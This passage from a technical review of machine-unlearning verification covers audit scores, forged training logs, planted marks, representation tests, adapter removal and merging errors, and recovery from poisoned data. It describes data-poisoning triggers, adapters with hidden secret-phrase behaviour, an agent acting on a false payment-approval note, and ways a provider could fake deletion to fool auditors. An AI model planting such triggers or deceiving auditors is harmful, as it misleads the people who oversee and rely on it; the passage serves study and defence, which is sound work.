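| Forgetting | 0.904 | 0.927 | 0.575 | 0.887 |
| Other knowledge | 0.631 | 0.955 | 0.569 | 0.380 |
| Resistance to outsiders | 0.753 | 0.993 | 0.769 | 0.833 |
| Auditability | 0.944 | 0.997 | 0.846 | 0.993 |

The TOFU figures are for the 8-billion-parameter model with a tenth of the data deleted. The large gain in other knowledge comes from letting the original model write the answers, so it is weak evidence of how well the deletion worked. On the news articles, the deleted and retained texts overlapped so much that the filter also blocked correct answers.

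### What a high audit score supports

GapWiden trains the model on the same quantity that the audit measures. A score of 6 means a typical token of the deleted answer has become about 400 times less likely (e^6 ≈ 403). This target isn't based on a reference model retrained without the deleted data, which might still assign a reasonable probability to some of those answers. A near-perfect AUC after GapWiden shows the training worked, but a provider could get the same result from a model that had only learned to recognise the forget set.

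Damage to the model can also produce a high score. GradDiff, which raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, had an AUC of 1.000 on the 3-billion-parameter model. In sample answers to deleted questions, a model treated with GradDiff repeated the word "Literature" 200 times.

The score gives limited support to the claim about weights, one of the four claims a provider might make. It shows that the new model assigns a lower probability to the deleted answers than the old one did, but not that its weights are close to those of a retrained model. The score provides no evidence about storage, and the provider needs the deleted records to calculate it.

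With GapVeil, the claim about the service is false because the answers come from the old model, which was trained on the deleted data. The claim about copies is also false because the system needs the old model to run. Even a provider that uses only the audit score has to keep the old model until the audit is over, and once the provider deletes it, nobody can repeat the calculation.

The original model still contains the data that the person asked to have deleted, and a filter controls what reaches the public. The filter may also replace true statements with false ones. In one example, the original model correctly described an invented geologist as a faculty member at the University of Karachi. With the filter in place, one answer said she had no ties to any educational institution. If she were a real person, the filter would have addressed her privacy problem by giving out false information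 about her.

The figures for resistance to outsiders are also too favourable. Tiwary and colleagues calculate them as 2(1 − AUC), capped at 1, so an outsider's AUC of 0.39 counts as perfect resistance, even though the outsider could reverse their guesses and reach 0.61. They acknowledge this and separately measure separation in either direction. After the remedy, an outsider who chose the better direction would have an AUC between 0.61 and 0.65 for every method. That is a clear improvement for GradDiff, which started at 0.87. But CEU, which suppresses the correct next token, started at 0.61 and gradient ascent at 0.60, so the remedy made neither safer by this measure.

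### What each level of access reveals

A verifier can run membership tests on the new model's outputs, but needs a retrained reference model to know what result to expect (the purpose of the reference gate). An outsider probably learns little about a single deleted question, judging by FUMA, but larger deletions are easier to notice. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that could detect with over 90% accuracy whether a language model had been through an approximate deletion, even from its responses to unrelated prompts. The deletions they tested removed a whole area of hazardous knowledge. They also found that outputs can show whether a particular query belongs to the forget set.

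A verifier with outputs from both the old and new versions of the model can calculate the audit score and see that the model changed on the records in question, which is better evidence than the new model's outputs alone. An outsider can use the same change to identify deleted records or extract their text. Withdrawing the old version does not fully prevent this, because anyone who expected a deletion could have saved the old outputs. In the 2021 experiments on classifiers, the attack failed if the provider published only the predicted label, but it still worked if the provider also published that label's probability. A verifier limited to labels would also lose most of the evidence.

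A verifier with the full weights can add gradient tests and inspect the model without relying on the provider's interface. But an outsider with the weights may also be able to find the deleted question almost every time, at least under FUMA's conditions. Simple models can leak even more. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports nearly perfect reconstructions of records deleted from linear regression models. Tiwary and colleagues warn that GapWiden would carry severe privacy risks in a model with public weights, because an attacker could use the gap it creates to extract the deleted data.

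A provider can give an auditor more access than it gives the public. The auditor would then learn whose data the provider deleted, unless the evidence is a cryptographic proof that hides the data from the auditor.

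## Why a finished model cannot prove what it was trained on

An auditor with all of a model's weights still can't be certain whether a particular record was in the training data, because different datasets can produce the same weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) concludes that a provider cannot prove a deletion by pointing to the finished model. A deletion claim therefore has to be about the procedure that produced the model.

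### One model, two possible histories

Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards the average of a batch. A batch with the values 2 and 6 has an average of 4, so it moves the weight to 2. A batch with the values 3 and 5 has the same average, so it also moves the weight to 2. Nobody who sees only the final weight can tell whether the 6 was in the training data.

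Thudi and colleagues compare training to building a Lego castle with blocks borrowed from friends. Two friends lend identical blocks, and the builder uses only one. When its owner asks for it back, the builder returns the unused block and leaves the castle as it is. A provider with two identical records could treat a deletion request the same way. If "deleted" means only that training without the record could have produced the same weights, the provider can comply without changing the model. The same weights then count as both unlearned and not unlearned, which Thudi and colleagues take as a sign that the definition is wrong.

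Certified unlearning does not avoid this problem, because it compares distributions of models and a finished model is a single draw from one distribution. Similarly, one roll of a six does not show whether a die is loaded. Thudi and colleagues add that a provider who can choose how batches are sampled during training could in principle match the whole distribution without removing anything. The definition therefore has a clear meaning only if the training procedure, including the sampling, is fixed. A membership test can still show that one training history is more likely than another, but it cannot prove which one occurred.

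### The role of numerical tolerance

A provider could offer more than the final weights. It could keep a training log with the weights before and after each step and the batch used in between. A verifier would then repeat each step and accept it if

‖w_{t+1} − g(w_t, B_t)‖ ≤ τ

Here w_t stands for the weights before step t, B_t for the batch, g for the training rule and τ for a small tolerance. If every step passes and no batch contains the deleted record, the log seems to show that the model never trained on it.

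The verifier needs the tolerance because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. A computer that kept only three significant digits would still have 1,000 after adding 4 to it twice, but would get 1,010 if it added the two 4s together first. Graphics processors add numbers in varying orders, so an honest repetition of a training step can differ slightly from the original.

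The tolerance also lets a log that lists the wrong records pass, as long as every step lands within τ of the recorded weights. Researchers first proposed training logs to show who had trained a model, and a thief who had stolen only the final weights would find one hard to fake. But a provider who wants to fake a deletion already has the genuine log, and only has to substitute other records in the steps that used the deleted one.

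Large batches make this easier, because averaging cancels out the differences between records. Suppose all records come from the same source, and the updates they would cause individually have a total variance of σ². For batches of b records, the variance of the average update is σ²/b. The chance that a batch's update is further than τ from the overall mean is then at most

σ² / (bτ²)

The probability that two independent batches are both within τ of the mean, and so within 2τ of each other, is at least (1 − σ²/(bτ²))². With σ² = 1 and τ = 0.1, this lower bound is 81% for batches of 1,000 records and 98% for batches of 10,000. Thudi and colleagues extend this argument to whole logs, proving that for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger one whose logs could equally have come from entirely different records.

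The proof assumes that the provider has unlimited fresh data and can choose any batch size, and it does not show what the replacement records would look like. In experiments with a small network for handwritten digits, substituted batches reproduced single training steps with errors below 10⁻⁴, and as low as about 10⁻⁶ with large batches. Thudi and colleagues do not settle how much error a verifier should tolerate, and they accept that a stricter check might catch their substitutions.

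They recommend that providers give auditable evidence that they ran a suitable deletion procedure. Even a proof that a computation used certain data would not be enough by itself, because a provider could first find substitute records and then compute with them honestly. The verifier also needs some control over where the data came from. Several later systems, including *zkUnlearner* (2025), use zero-knowledge proofs to try to resist such substitutions.

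### How hard an exact match is

The obvious reply is to allow no error when matching a training step. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which no other set of training samples could have produced exactly the same step. A verifier can check these conditions efficiently on the saved weights, and they held at every point the researchers sampled. The paper reports that some of these provably unique steps count as forgeable under the earlier, looser definition. The difference matters in practice because small errors grow during training and lead to noticeably different final models.

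Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, object that a verifier can demand a perfect match only with the original hardware and software. They measured the largest error from honestly repeating the training steps of a small digit classifier, using two models of graphics processor:

| Settings | Same processor | Different processor |
|---|---|---|
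| Normal | about 10⁻⁸ | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Fixed order of operations | 0 | about 10⁻⁶ |

Replacing every record in a batch caused errors at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in the two more precise number formats, and about 100 times in the least precise one. Replacing a single record in a large batch was sometimes much harder to detect. With the least precise format and batches of 100, the error was sometimes no larger than an honest one. But a record normally appears once in every pass through the data, so a false log has to account for each appearance, and the size of the error varied greatly during training.

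A careful verifier can therefore catch the known substitutions, but setting the tolerance is difficult. Suppose the verifier measures errors of 10⁻⁸ on its own processor and sets the tolerance there. An honest provider who trained on the other processor could have an error of 10⁻⁶ and fail. If the verifier raises the tolerance to avoid this, larger errors from a dishonest provider will also pass.

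No one has ruled out exact substitution in general either. Suliman and colleagues prove that it is impossible in fully connected networks that train on one record at a time. With larger batches, infinitely many other batches can give the same update, but most contain impossible data, such as pixels with fractional or negative brightness. They conjecture, but have not proved, that finding a valid batch is computationally infeasible.

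Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, estimate how rare suitable substitutes are. For a record described by d numbers, they show that under certain conditions the volume of possible records that match an update to within τ shrinks at least as fast as

τ^((d − r)/2)

where r is a number smaller than d that depends on the model. With d = 10 and r = 2, a tolerance ten times as strict reduces this bound by a factor of 10,000. This may seem to contradict the finding that large batches nearly always match, but that result fixes the tolerance and lets the batch grow, while this one fixes the batch and shrinks the tolerance.

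Dixit and colleagues conclude that a dishonest provider would have to use unusual records, which a statistical check of the training data could expose. But the calculation gives the chance of finding a substitute at random, and a provider would search for one deliberately. The check also requires the verifier to see the data.

These replies restore much of the value of a complete training log, but the final weights alone are no more informative than before. The log also has to begin with random weights. If it begins with a model that has already trained on the record, every later step can match perfectly without the record appearing in the log. This is a particular problem for fine-tuned language models, whose fine-tuning logs start from a pretrained model. Suliman and colleagues acknowledge that repeating every step may also be impossible for large models trained on web-scale data.

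### Marks planted before training

The people who supply the data can give a verifier information that the weights alone do not. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method, later named Athena, in which users plant secret marks in their data before handing it over. To mark photographs, a user picks four random pixels and a random label, alters those pixels in some of the photographs and gives all the altered ones that label. A model trained on them learns to predict the chosen label whenever the pattern appears, which a model not trained on them would do only by coincidence.

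After requesting deletion, the user sends the model n new marked photographs and counts how often it gives the chosen label. The chance of this for each photograph is p if the provider has kept the data and q if it has deleted it. The user can estimate p before requesting deletion, and can estimate q by trying a pattern the model has never seen. If the queries are independent, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution:

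Pr[k hits] = C(n, k) · s^k · (1 − s)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k queries from n, and s is either p or q.

Suppose p = 0.8, q = 0.1 and n = 5, and the user accuses the provider after three or more hits. If the provider has deleted the data, the risk of a false accusation is about 0.86%. If the provider has kept the data, the risk of missing the failure is 5.8%. With 30 queries and a threshold of ten hits, these risks fall to about 0.05% and less than one in 200 million.

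In the experiments, 5% of users marked half of their data. This barely affected the model's ordinary accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.03% to 90.54%. The last column below gives the calculated risk of missing a failed deletion with 30 queries, when the user accepts a 0.1% risk of a false accusation:

| Data | Provider's response to marks | p | q | Risk of missing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
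| CIFAR-10 photographs | none | 95.67% | 7.75% | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | tries to remove them | 75.90% | 10.99% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| News articles | none | 95.64% | 26.49% | 6.6 × 10⁻¹² |

These tiny risks are based on average values of p and q, but some users are far from average. When Sommer and colleagues accounted for differences between users, the risk of missing a failed deletion was 3.8% for a single CIFAR-10 user. It fell below 0.001% when three users combined their results.

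Differences between users can also lead to false accusations. Some users had high hit rates even though the model had never trained on their data, probably because somebody else had chosen a similar pattern and the same label. If this raises a user's q to 90%, about 27 of 30 queries will be hits and the user will accuse an honest provider. More queries would only make the user more confident in the wrong answer. Sommer and colleagues suggest that each user plant several marks and rely on the one with the lowest hit rate.

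The method works only if users mark their data before the provider collects it. Each user also needs a few dozen records and must query the model anonymously. Otherwise, the provider could give each user answers from a model that leaves out only that user's data. The marks may also fade if the provider keeps training the model on new data. *SMS* (2025) describes a related scheme in which the data owner creates the mark and the provider embeds it in the model, so this scheme needs the provider's cooperation from the start.

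A surviving mark is strong evidence that the provider has not deleted the data, if coincidence is unlikely. Its absence is weaker evidence of deletion because, as with a canary, the provider could suppress the mark without deleting the data. *TruVRF* (2024) points out that defences against planted patterns may remove the mark. The test is more reliable for an honest provider, which can plant marks to check its own deletion system for bugs.

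### Looking inside the model

In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) report that a provider who controls a model's answers can pass output-only tests without changing the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes between receiving an input and producing an answer. Their test, Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), compares these representations before and after the claimed deletion.

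The verifier runs the forget set through both the original model and the new one, and takes four measurements for each record:

- **Active units:** how far the set of internal units that respond most strongly to the record has changed.
- **Position:** how far the whole list of numbers for the record has turned in a new direction.
- **Neighbours:** how many of the records that the model represents most similarly are no longer the same ones.
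- **Support:** whether the record has become less similar to its closest relatives from a suitable class, compared with how similar other records are to theirs.

To calculate the neighbour measure, the verifier divides the number of neighbours found in both lists by the number found in either, and subtracts the result from 1. If a record has five neighbours in each model and two appear in both lists, the lists contain eight different records, and the score is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

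Any further training can change these numbers, even if the provider deletes nothing, so the verifier takes the same measurements on a control group from the retain set. The control group is the same size as the forget set and, when the request concerns individual records, has the same mix of classes. For each measure, the verifier subtracts the control group's average from the forget set's average.

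To find out how large a difference could arise by chance, the verifier repeatedly shuffles which records count as deleted and which as controls. It rescales the four real differences by the variation it finds and takes the second largest as the score. If the rescaled differences are 4.1, 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4, the score is 3.0. The verifier accepts the deletion if the score exceeds the limit set by the shuffled results. At least two measures therefore have to show a clear change, but which two can vary by deletion method.

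Zhou and colleagues tested RUV on three collections of images with six deletion methods, including full retraining. RUV was correct 98.9% of the time when the provider had removed a whole class or person, and 94.9% of the time when the provider had removed individual records. In one set of tests, leaving out the control group reduced accuracy from 99.1% to 84.2% for classes and from 95.7% to 77.4% for individual records.

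RUV also usually rejected models that had changed for other reasons. For individual records, it correctly rejected 94.7% of models that had only been trained further on all the data, 93.7% of those from which the provider had deleted the wrong records, and 92.9% of those that had been trained further on the records that should have been deleted.

The figures of 98.9% and 94.9% show how often RUV accepted a model after the provider had run a deletion method, and four of the six methods were approximate. One was SCRUB, which left detectable traces in the per-record tests on image classifiers. RUV can therefore accept a model that still contains some influence from the forget set. In another experiment, the provider retrained without only part of the data it had been asked to delete:

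| Share of the request carried out | Accepted, whole class | Accepted, individual records |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| 75% | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 96.1% |

A provider that ignored a quarter of the request would usually pass. RUV is good at detecting providers that did nothing, but much less reliable at detecting those that stopped too early.

The verifier needs the forget set, some retained records and a way to run both models, but not the weights or the training log. The provider therefore again has to keep the original model until the audit is over. All the main experiments used image classifiers, so the accuracy figures may not carry over to language models.

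RUV also assumes that the software running the models reports their internal states accurately. A provider who controls that software could report invented states, or submit one model for the audit and serve another. An auditor therefore needs separate assurance that the states are real and that the audited model is the one being served, for instance from hardware that certifies which code it runs.

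## Removing an adapter and checking that the original model is back

A verifier can check that the original model is back by comparing the digest of the restored weights with that of the original weights, whatever happened in between. But the digests match only if the provider restores the weights exactly, and whether it can do so depends on how it trained, stored and used the adapter.

### When deleting an adapter is exact

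The 2025 version of *Unlearning at Scale* includes a guarantee for adapters. Abdullah X writes a model with M adapters as

θ = θ₀ + P₁ + P₂ + … + P_M

Here θ₀ is the base model's weights, and each P is the product BA of an adapter trained on one group of records. If the base stayed frozen, the records in group j could change the weights only through P_j, so leaving out P_j removes their influence exactly. Before deleting anything, the procedure checks that the base stayed frozen and that nobody has merged P_j into it. If either check fails, it instead replays the training log without the records. The paper's experiments tested log replay and not adapter deletion, so only this arithmetic supports the guarantee of exact removal.

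Another condition is that nothing else has learned from the adapter's outputs. Suppose the provider trained a second adapter while the first was active. In the earlier one-weight example, the shifts were 5 for record A and −1.5 for record B. If each shift is an adapter, deleting the first leaves a shift of −1.5, but an adapter trained on B alone would have produced a shift of 1. The base model is intact, but the second adapter still depends on record A.

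If all three conditions hold, the natural check is to compare hashes of the base weights. The provider, or the publisher of a public base model, records a hash before anyone attaches an adapter, and the verifier computes it again after the removal. A match covers every weight and therefore every possible prompt, which no behavioural test can do. The recorded hash has to be stored where the provider can't change it later. It should also be computed over the weight values in a fixed order rather than over the whole file, because saving the same weights in a different layout changes the file's hash.

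After the deletion, Abdullah X's procedure briefly trains the model further on the retain set. If this training changes the base weights, the digests will no longer match, so the verifier has to compare them before the training begins.

### Why merging is hard to undo

Providers merge adapters because running one separately takes extra time. In *Sol-H3* (2026), which describes ways to speed up a generative model, an optimised separate adapter was still 3.24% slower than merged weights. The merged weights also gave different numerical results from the separate adapter, because computers round the sum of the original and adapter weights when they store it.

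Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.0078 apart just above 1.0 and about 0.0039 apart just below it. Suppose a base weight is 1.0 and the adapter adds 0.003. The sum, 1.003, rounds to 1.0, so the merge leaves the weight unchanged. If the provider later subtracts 0.003, the result is 0.997, which rounds to about 0.996 instead of the original 1.0.

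More careful arithmetic would not help. A base weight of 0.996 plus the same 0.003 also rounds to 1.0, so someone with only the merged weight and the adapter can't tell which of the two base weights was the original.

Subtracting the update sometimes restores the original weight. If the base weight is 1.5 and the update is 0.003, the merged value of 1.503 rounds to 1.5, and subtracting the update gives 1.497, which also rounds to 1.5. Subtraction can fail when the merged value lies in or next to a range where the format is coarser than it was around the original weight. In an extreme case, adding an update of 0.5 to a weight of 0.001 gives a sum that rounds to 0.5, and subtracting the update leaves 0. Subtraction may well restore most of a model's weights, but a single wrong weight among billions changes the digest.

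Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured how much of an adapter gets lost in a merge. They had trained a deliberately small update to a version of Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5 with 120 billion parameters. The median change to a weight was only 1.5% of the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values, and merging moved just 2.6% of the weights the adapter covered. The table shows how much of the update's overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared changes) remained after ordinary rounding:

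| Where the adapter was merged | Share of the update that remained |
|---|---|
| bfloat16 release | 34% |
| Compressed release, 8-bit and 4-bit weights together | 7% |
| Compressed release, 4-bit weights only | 0% |

A verifier who hashed only the 4-bit weights would therefore find an exact match with the base model, even though the provider had merged the adapter. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) reports a similar result for behaviour. A simple merge into a 4-bit model removed almost all of the adapter's effect, leaving accuracy at 75.6%, compared with 74.0% for the base model without an adapter.

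Tests of a merged model do not reliably show what the adapter does when run separately. If a provider merges a harmful adapter into a 4-bit model and finds no harmful behaviour, the adapter file may still be dangerous to anyone who runs it unmerged. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) addressed this problem by setting a rule in advance. Results from merged models would count only if merged and unmerged versions gave the same answer to at least 99% of 3,406 test prompts and the main rates differed by no more than two percentage points. The study used unmerged adapters for all but one check.

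It is safer to keep an untouched copy of the base model, because the provider can then discard the merged model instead of subtracting the adapter from its weights.

### Scoring recovery from a model's answers

Where no digest can match, a verifier can still measure how close the recovered model's answers are to the original's. Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, proposes a score for this. The paper divides a model into core weights θ and removable weights φ, such as an adapter, and defines an unload operation that keeps the first and discards the second:

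K: (θ, φ) → (θ, ∅)

The score, called the Recoverability Factor, compares the original model f₀ with the adapted model and with the model after rollback:

RF = 1 − D(f₀ ‖ f_recovered) / D(f₀ ‖ f_adapted)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over a fixed set of prompts. It measures how far one set of output probabilities is from another, and it is zero only if they are identical. If the adapter caused a divergence of 2.0 and the rollback reduced it to 0.5, the factor is 1 − 0.5 / 2.0 = 0.75. Konduru gives the range as 0 to 1, but the factor is negative if the rollback increases the divergence. For example, a divergence of 3.0 after rollback would give −0.5.

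The main experiments used the language models Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. Unloading an adapter brought the divergence below one millionth, which gave a factor of 1. When Konduru changed the core weights directly, the factor was 0 at every strength tested. The weakest change left a divergence of 0.169 in the smaller model and 0.355 in the larger one, and the strongest left about 15 in both.

By design, unloading an adapter leaves the original weights θ unchanged, so the model gives the same answers as the original under the same conditions. The experiment is still a useful check that the software leaves θ unchanged, but correct code could hardly have produced a different result.

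The score of zero for changed weights depends on nobody having kept a copy of the original. Konduru states this assumption and explains that the divergence is the same before and after the reset because nothing restored the weights. The comparison is uneven, though, because the frozen base in the adapter experiment is a saved copy of the original. A provider who fine-tuned every weight but kept the old file could load it and also score 1. Recovery depends on whether the original weights survive somewhere, and adapters are convenient mainly because they preserve those weights by default.

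Some of the reported figures are also contradictory or impossible. A second table gives recoverability for changed weights as 30%, 40% and 10% for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, which conflicts with the zeros. Konduru also reports the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.693. The paper states this limit, yet its table of partly removed adapters contains a value of 9.63. Another row pairs a Jensen–Shannon value of 0.665 with a KL divergence of 0.339, which would limit the Jensen–Shannon value to about 0.29. These errors make the figures for partial removal unreliable, but they don't affect the conclusion about complete removal, which doesn't depend on the experiment.

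Even with correct figures, the score covers only the prompts in the set. If an adapter changes the model's behaviour only when a secret phrase appears, the divergence on prompts without the phrase would be close to zero both before and after the rollback, and the factor would not show whether the hidden behaviour had gone. A hash comparison is therefore the better test where it is possible.

### What a membership test should show afterwards

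A provider may also want to run a membership inference test on the records that trained the adapter. Exact removal restores the base model, so the test must give the same score as it did for the base model. That score need not be 0.5, as with a retrained reference.

Suppose a hospital trains an adapter on its patient notes and uses notes from another hospital for comparison. The base model was trained on neither set, but it predicts the first hospital's notes more accurately, so the membership inference test gives an AUC of 0.58. The adapter raises the AUC to 0.83, and removing it brings the AUC back to 0.58. The provider could reach 0.5, which is chance level, only by altering the base model.

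After deleting an adapter, Abdullah X's procedure runs a membership test that requires an AUC near 0.5, and it uses log replay if the test fails. This test can reject a model retrained without the forget set. In a small experiment in the same paper, such a model had an AUC of 0.411, outside the accepted range.

Image classifiers show the same effect. *TrustErase* (Hendrix, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports the success rate of a membership attack on photographs from a deleted class, and treats lower rates as better. A retrained model scored 0.140 on CIFAR-10 and 0.308 on CIFAR-100. Several approximate methods scored 0.000 on both, so they rank above retraining on this measure.

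The base model's own score is the right reference for recovery, even if the base model was trained on some of the same records. In that case its score may be high, and the score should be just as high after the adapter is removed.

### Recovering from poisoned data

Recovery is much harder if the harm came from the base model's training data. In a poisoning attack, an attacker alters a small part of the data so that the model misbehaves. For example, a model that judges whether film reviews are positive might give the wrong answer whenever a review contains the word "Disney".

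Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested whether eight approximate deletion methods could remove the effects of poisoned training data. They used a ResNet-18 classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs and GPT-2 for film reviews, and poisoned 1.5% of the training data in most experiments. They gave each method the complete list of poisoned records and up to a tenth of the computation used for the original training. No method removed the effects of every attack.

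The success of further training on the clean data depended heavily on the type of poison. When 1,250 photographs were poisoned to lower the model's accuracy, it scored 69.62% on unseen photographs. Further training raised this to 86.69%, not far below the 89.24% of a retrained model. But this training typically failed against attacks that make the model misclassify particular chosen images, even though the model's general accuracy looked good.

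Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effect of poisoned records may persist. Poisoned records may move the model further than ordinary records do, so a method with a limited budget can't bring it back. They may also move it in a direction that clean data barely affects, so training on clean data never corrects the shift. Experiments with simple linear models supported both explanations, but the explanations are less certain for deep networks.

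One of the attacks also works as a test of deletion. The tester adds random noise ξ to some training photographs and keeps a record of it. After the deletion, the tester takes each clean photograph and computes g, which describes how the model's loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. The score for a photograph is

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (s‖g‖)

where s is the standard deviation of the noise and ⟨g, ξ⟩ adds up the products of matching entries. If the model is independent of the noise, the scores scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A trace of the noise pushes their average above 0. For 750 photographs, the standard error of that average is about 0.037, so an average of 0.2 would be strong evidence that the noise was still affecting the model. The test requires no shadow models.

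Most of the eight methods did well on a standard membership test, which applies one threshold to the loss, but the noise test showed that none of them had fully removed the photographs' influence. An auditor with only the standard result could have declared a still-poisoned model clean. The standard test was weak, detecting few of the records at a false positive rate of 1%. It also measures only how the model treats the poisoned records, while the damage from poisoning appears on other inputs. For example, a model could treat the altered reviews like any unseen text and still make errors on other text containing the word "Disney".

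This doesn't discredit membership inference as a whole, because the noise test is a kind of membership test for records the tester marked in advance, and the comparison did not include per-record tests such as U-LiRA. But a provider recovering from an attack should test directly for the harmful behaviour, in addition to any membership test.

The provider rarely has a complete list of the poisoned records, and without one even retraining can fail. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when 1% of the training set had been manipulated, knowing 80% of the manipulated data was not enough for retraining to remove the damage. In a dataset of 50,000 records, that would mean finding 400 of the 500 poisoned records and leaving the other 100 in the new model's training data. Schoepf and Foster (2024) also note in *Potion* that undetected poison puts the trigger back into the new model. The standard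 here should therefore be a model trained on clean data rather than one retrained without the known poison, but nobody can produce a clean model until they have found all the poison.

Approximate methods sometimes do better than retraining in this situation. Selective synaptic dampening removed one type of trigger when the provider knew only 10% of the manipulated data, probably because the unknown examples rely on the same weights that it shrinks for the known ones. Schoepf and Foster's improved version reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. These results may not carry over to other attacks, since *MUBox* (2025) found that the success of depoisoning varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings.

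If the poison reached the model only through an adapter, the provider only needs to discard the adapter, and can train a new one after cleaning the dataset.

### What survives the adapter

A matching digest shows that one set of weights is back to its original state. The adapter's influence may still exist elsewhere:

| What survives | How it carries the influence | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
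| Merged copy | Its weights include the update, in rounded form | Compare the digest of every stored and served model with the base |
| Combined adapter | It contains the removed adapter along with others | Rebuild it from the adapters that remain |
| Distilled model | It learned to imitate the adapted model's outputs | Retrain it without those outputs |
| Later adapter | It trained while the removed one was active | Retrain it on the restored base |
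| Cache or memory | It stores text or calculations from the adapted model | Clear everything created while the adapter was active |

Whether a provider can cut one adapter out of a combination depends on how it combined them. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) places the factors side by side, which gives a larger adapter whose update is the exact weighted sum of the originals, apart from tiny rounding errors. Each original keeps its own block, and the provider can delete that block. But if the provider averages the factors of two adapters separately, the result is

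½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)

Subtracting the first adapter's own term, B₁A₁, leaves the two mixed terms, and both still contain part of the first adapter.

Distilled models are harder to find, because they may contain none of the adapter's weights. Hendrix and colleagues sketch, but have not tested, a way for a provider to train a fresh adapter to match an old one's outputs. The old adapter's behaviour could then move to new weights that no file comparison would connect with the old ones. The provider therefore needs records of which model generated each model's training data.

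The problem is harder with AI agents that keep notes, write their own tools and reuse both in later tasks. Suppose a harmful adapter leads an agent to note that a customer has approved all future payments. Removing the adapter restores the model, but the restored model will still read the note and may act on it. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers on such agents and related systems. They observe that proving recovery requires covering every relevant place where the influence could become active again, whereas one successful path is enough to prove an attack. Most of the work they reviewed concerns blocking harmful material or containing it locally. They found little evidence on repairing what was derived from that material, or on what happens once the agent starts learning again.

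They recommend following the affected material over time instead of testing once after the repair. In the payment example, a verifier would trace what the agent wrote while the adapter was active and what it later derived from those notes, then let the agent resume work and check whether the false approval returned. This method is only as reliable as the records of where each piece of material came from. Without those records, the provider may have to restore a backup of the whole system from before it attached the adapter, and lose all the legitimate work done since.

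### An audit by a separate authority

TrustErase has a party other than the company that serves the model do the checking. It inserts a small fixed matrix C, called a passport, between the two factors of an adapter, so the update is BCA instead of BA. Each class of images the model might have to forget has its own passport, while A and B are shared and are trained to work with all the passports. With the passport for cats in place, for example, the model stops predicting "cat" but still recognises everything else.

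Before release, the passport disappears into the adapter. The provider splits C into two factors, C₁ and C₂, and publishes B′ = BC₁ and A′ = C₂A, which look like an ordinary adapter. A Verification Authority keeps the private A and B, and can recover the passport from a released adapter:

Ĉ = B⁺B′A′A⁺

B⁺ and A⁺ are pseudoinverses, which undo multiplication by B and A as far as possible. If Ĉ is within a tolerance of 0.01 of the expected passport, the authority certifies that the adapter has the promised configuration. Rounding errors in honest runs were only about one millionth.

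On CIFAR-10, the model never recognised the deleted class and correctly classified 96.82% of photographs from the other classes, compared with 96.50% for a retrained model. Switching passports takes no further training, but the provider must decide in advance what it might need to remove. Hendrix and colleagues tested up to 100 removal targets.

The recovered passport is not enough to certify an adapter, because the formula ignores some changes to the update. Suppose B is a column with the entries 2 and 0, A is 3 and C is 0.5. The correct update is a column with the entries 3 and 0, and the formula returns 0.5. If a provider releases an update with the entries 3 and 7, the formula still returns 0.5, because B⁺ multiplies the second entry by zero. Real adapters leave far more room for such changes. Hendrix and colleagues tested the effect of adding random noise to the passport, but that test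 would not reveal such changes.

They also propose comparing the adapter's behaviour with that of a correct reference, which might catch the extra change if the test images reveal it. But in the detailed protocol, the authority builds the model for this comparison from the recovered passport, so that model would not contain the change. Since the authority has A, B and C, it could detect the change by comparing B′A′ with BCA directly.

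The authority is also less independent than its name suggests, because it trains the model, creates the passports and holds all the secrets. The protocol assumes that it is honest. Users have to send the authority the adapter they received, which is impossible for someone who can only query the model over the internet.

Even a perfect audit would show only that the adapter has the right configuration. The shared A and B were trained on photographs from every class, including those the model appears to have forgotten, so those photographs still influence the weights. The companies that serve the model also hold all the passports and could bring a class back at any time. TrustErase can support the claim that a particular adapter suppresses a class, but not that the data is gone. Hendrix and colleagues leave for future work a cryptographic version that outsiders could check without trusting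 the authority.

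## Reproducing the model by replaying its training log

If the unwanted data went into the base weights, the provider could go back to a checkpoint saved before the data came in, but it would lose everything the model learned afterwards. Replaying the rest of the training from that checkpoint without the data avoids this loss. If the replay is exact, it always produces the same weights, so a verifier can check them bit by bit against a second replay. *Unlearning at Scale*, by Abdullah X, presents a system for this. The August 2026 version tests it on models with billions of parameters, but makes narrower claims than the 2025 version.

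### What the log holds

A training program usually splits its data into microbatches, groups of records small enough for the processor's memory. It adds up the gradients from several microbatches and then updates the weights once. Abdullah X's program writes a 32-byte log entry for each microbatch:

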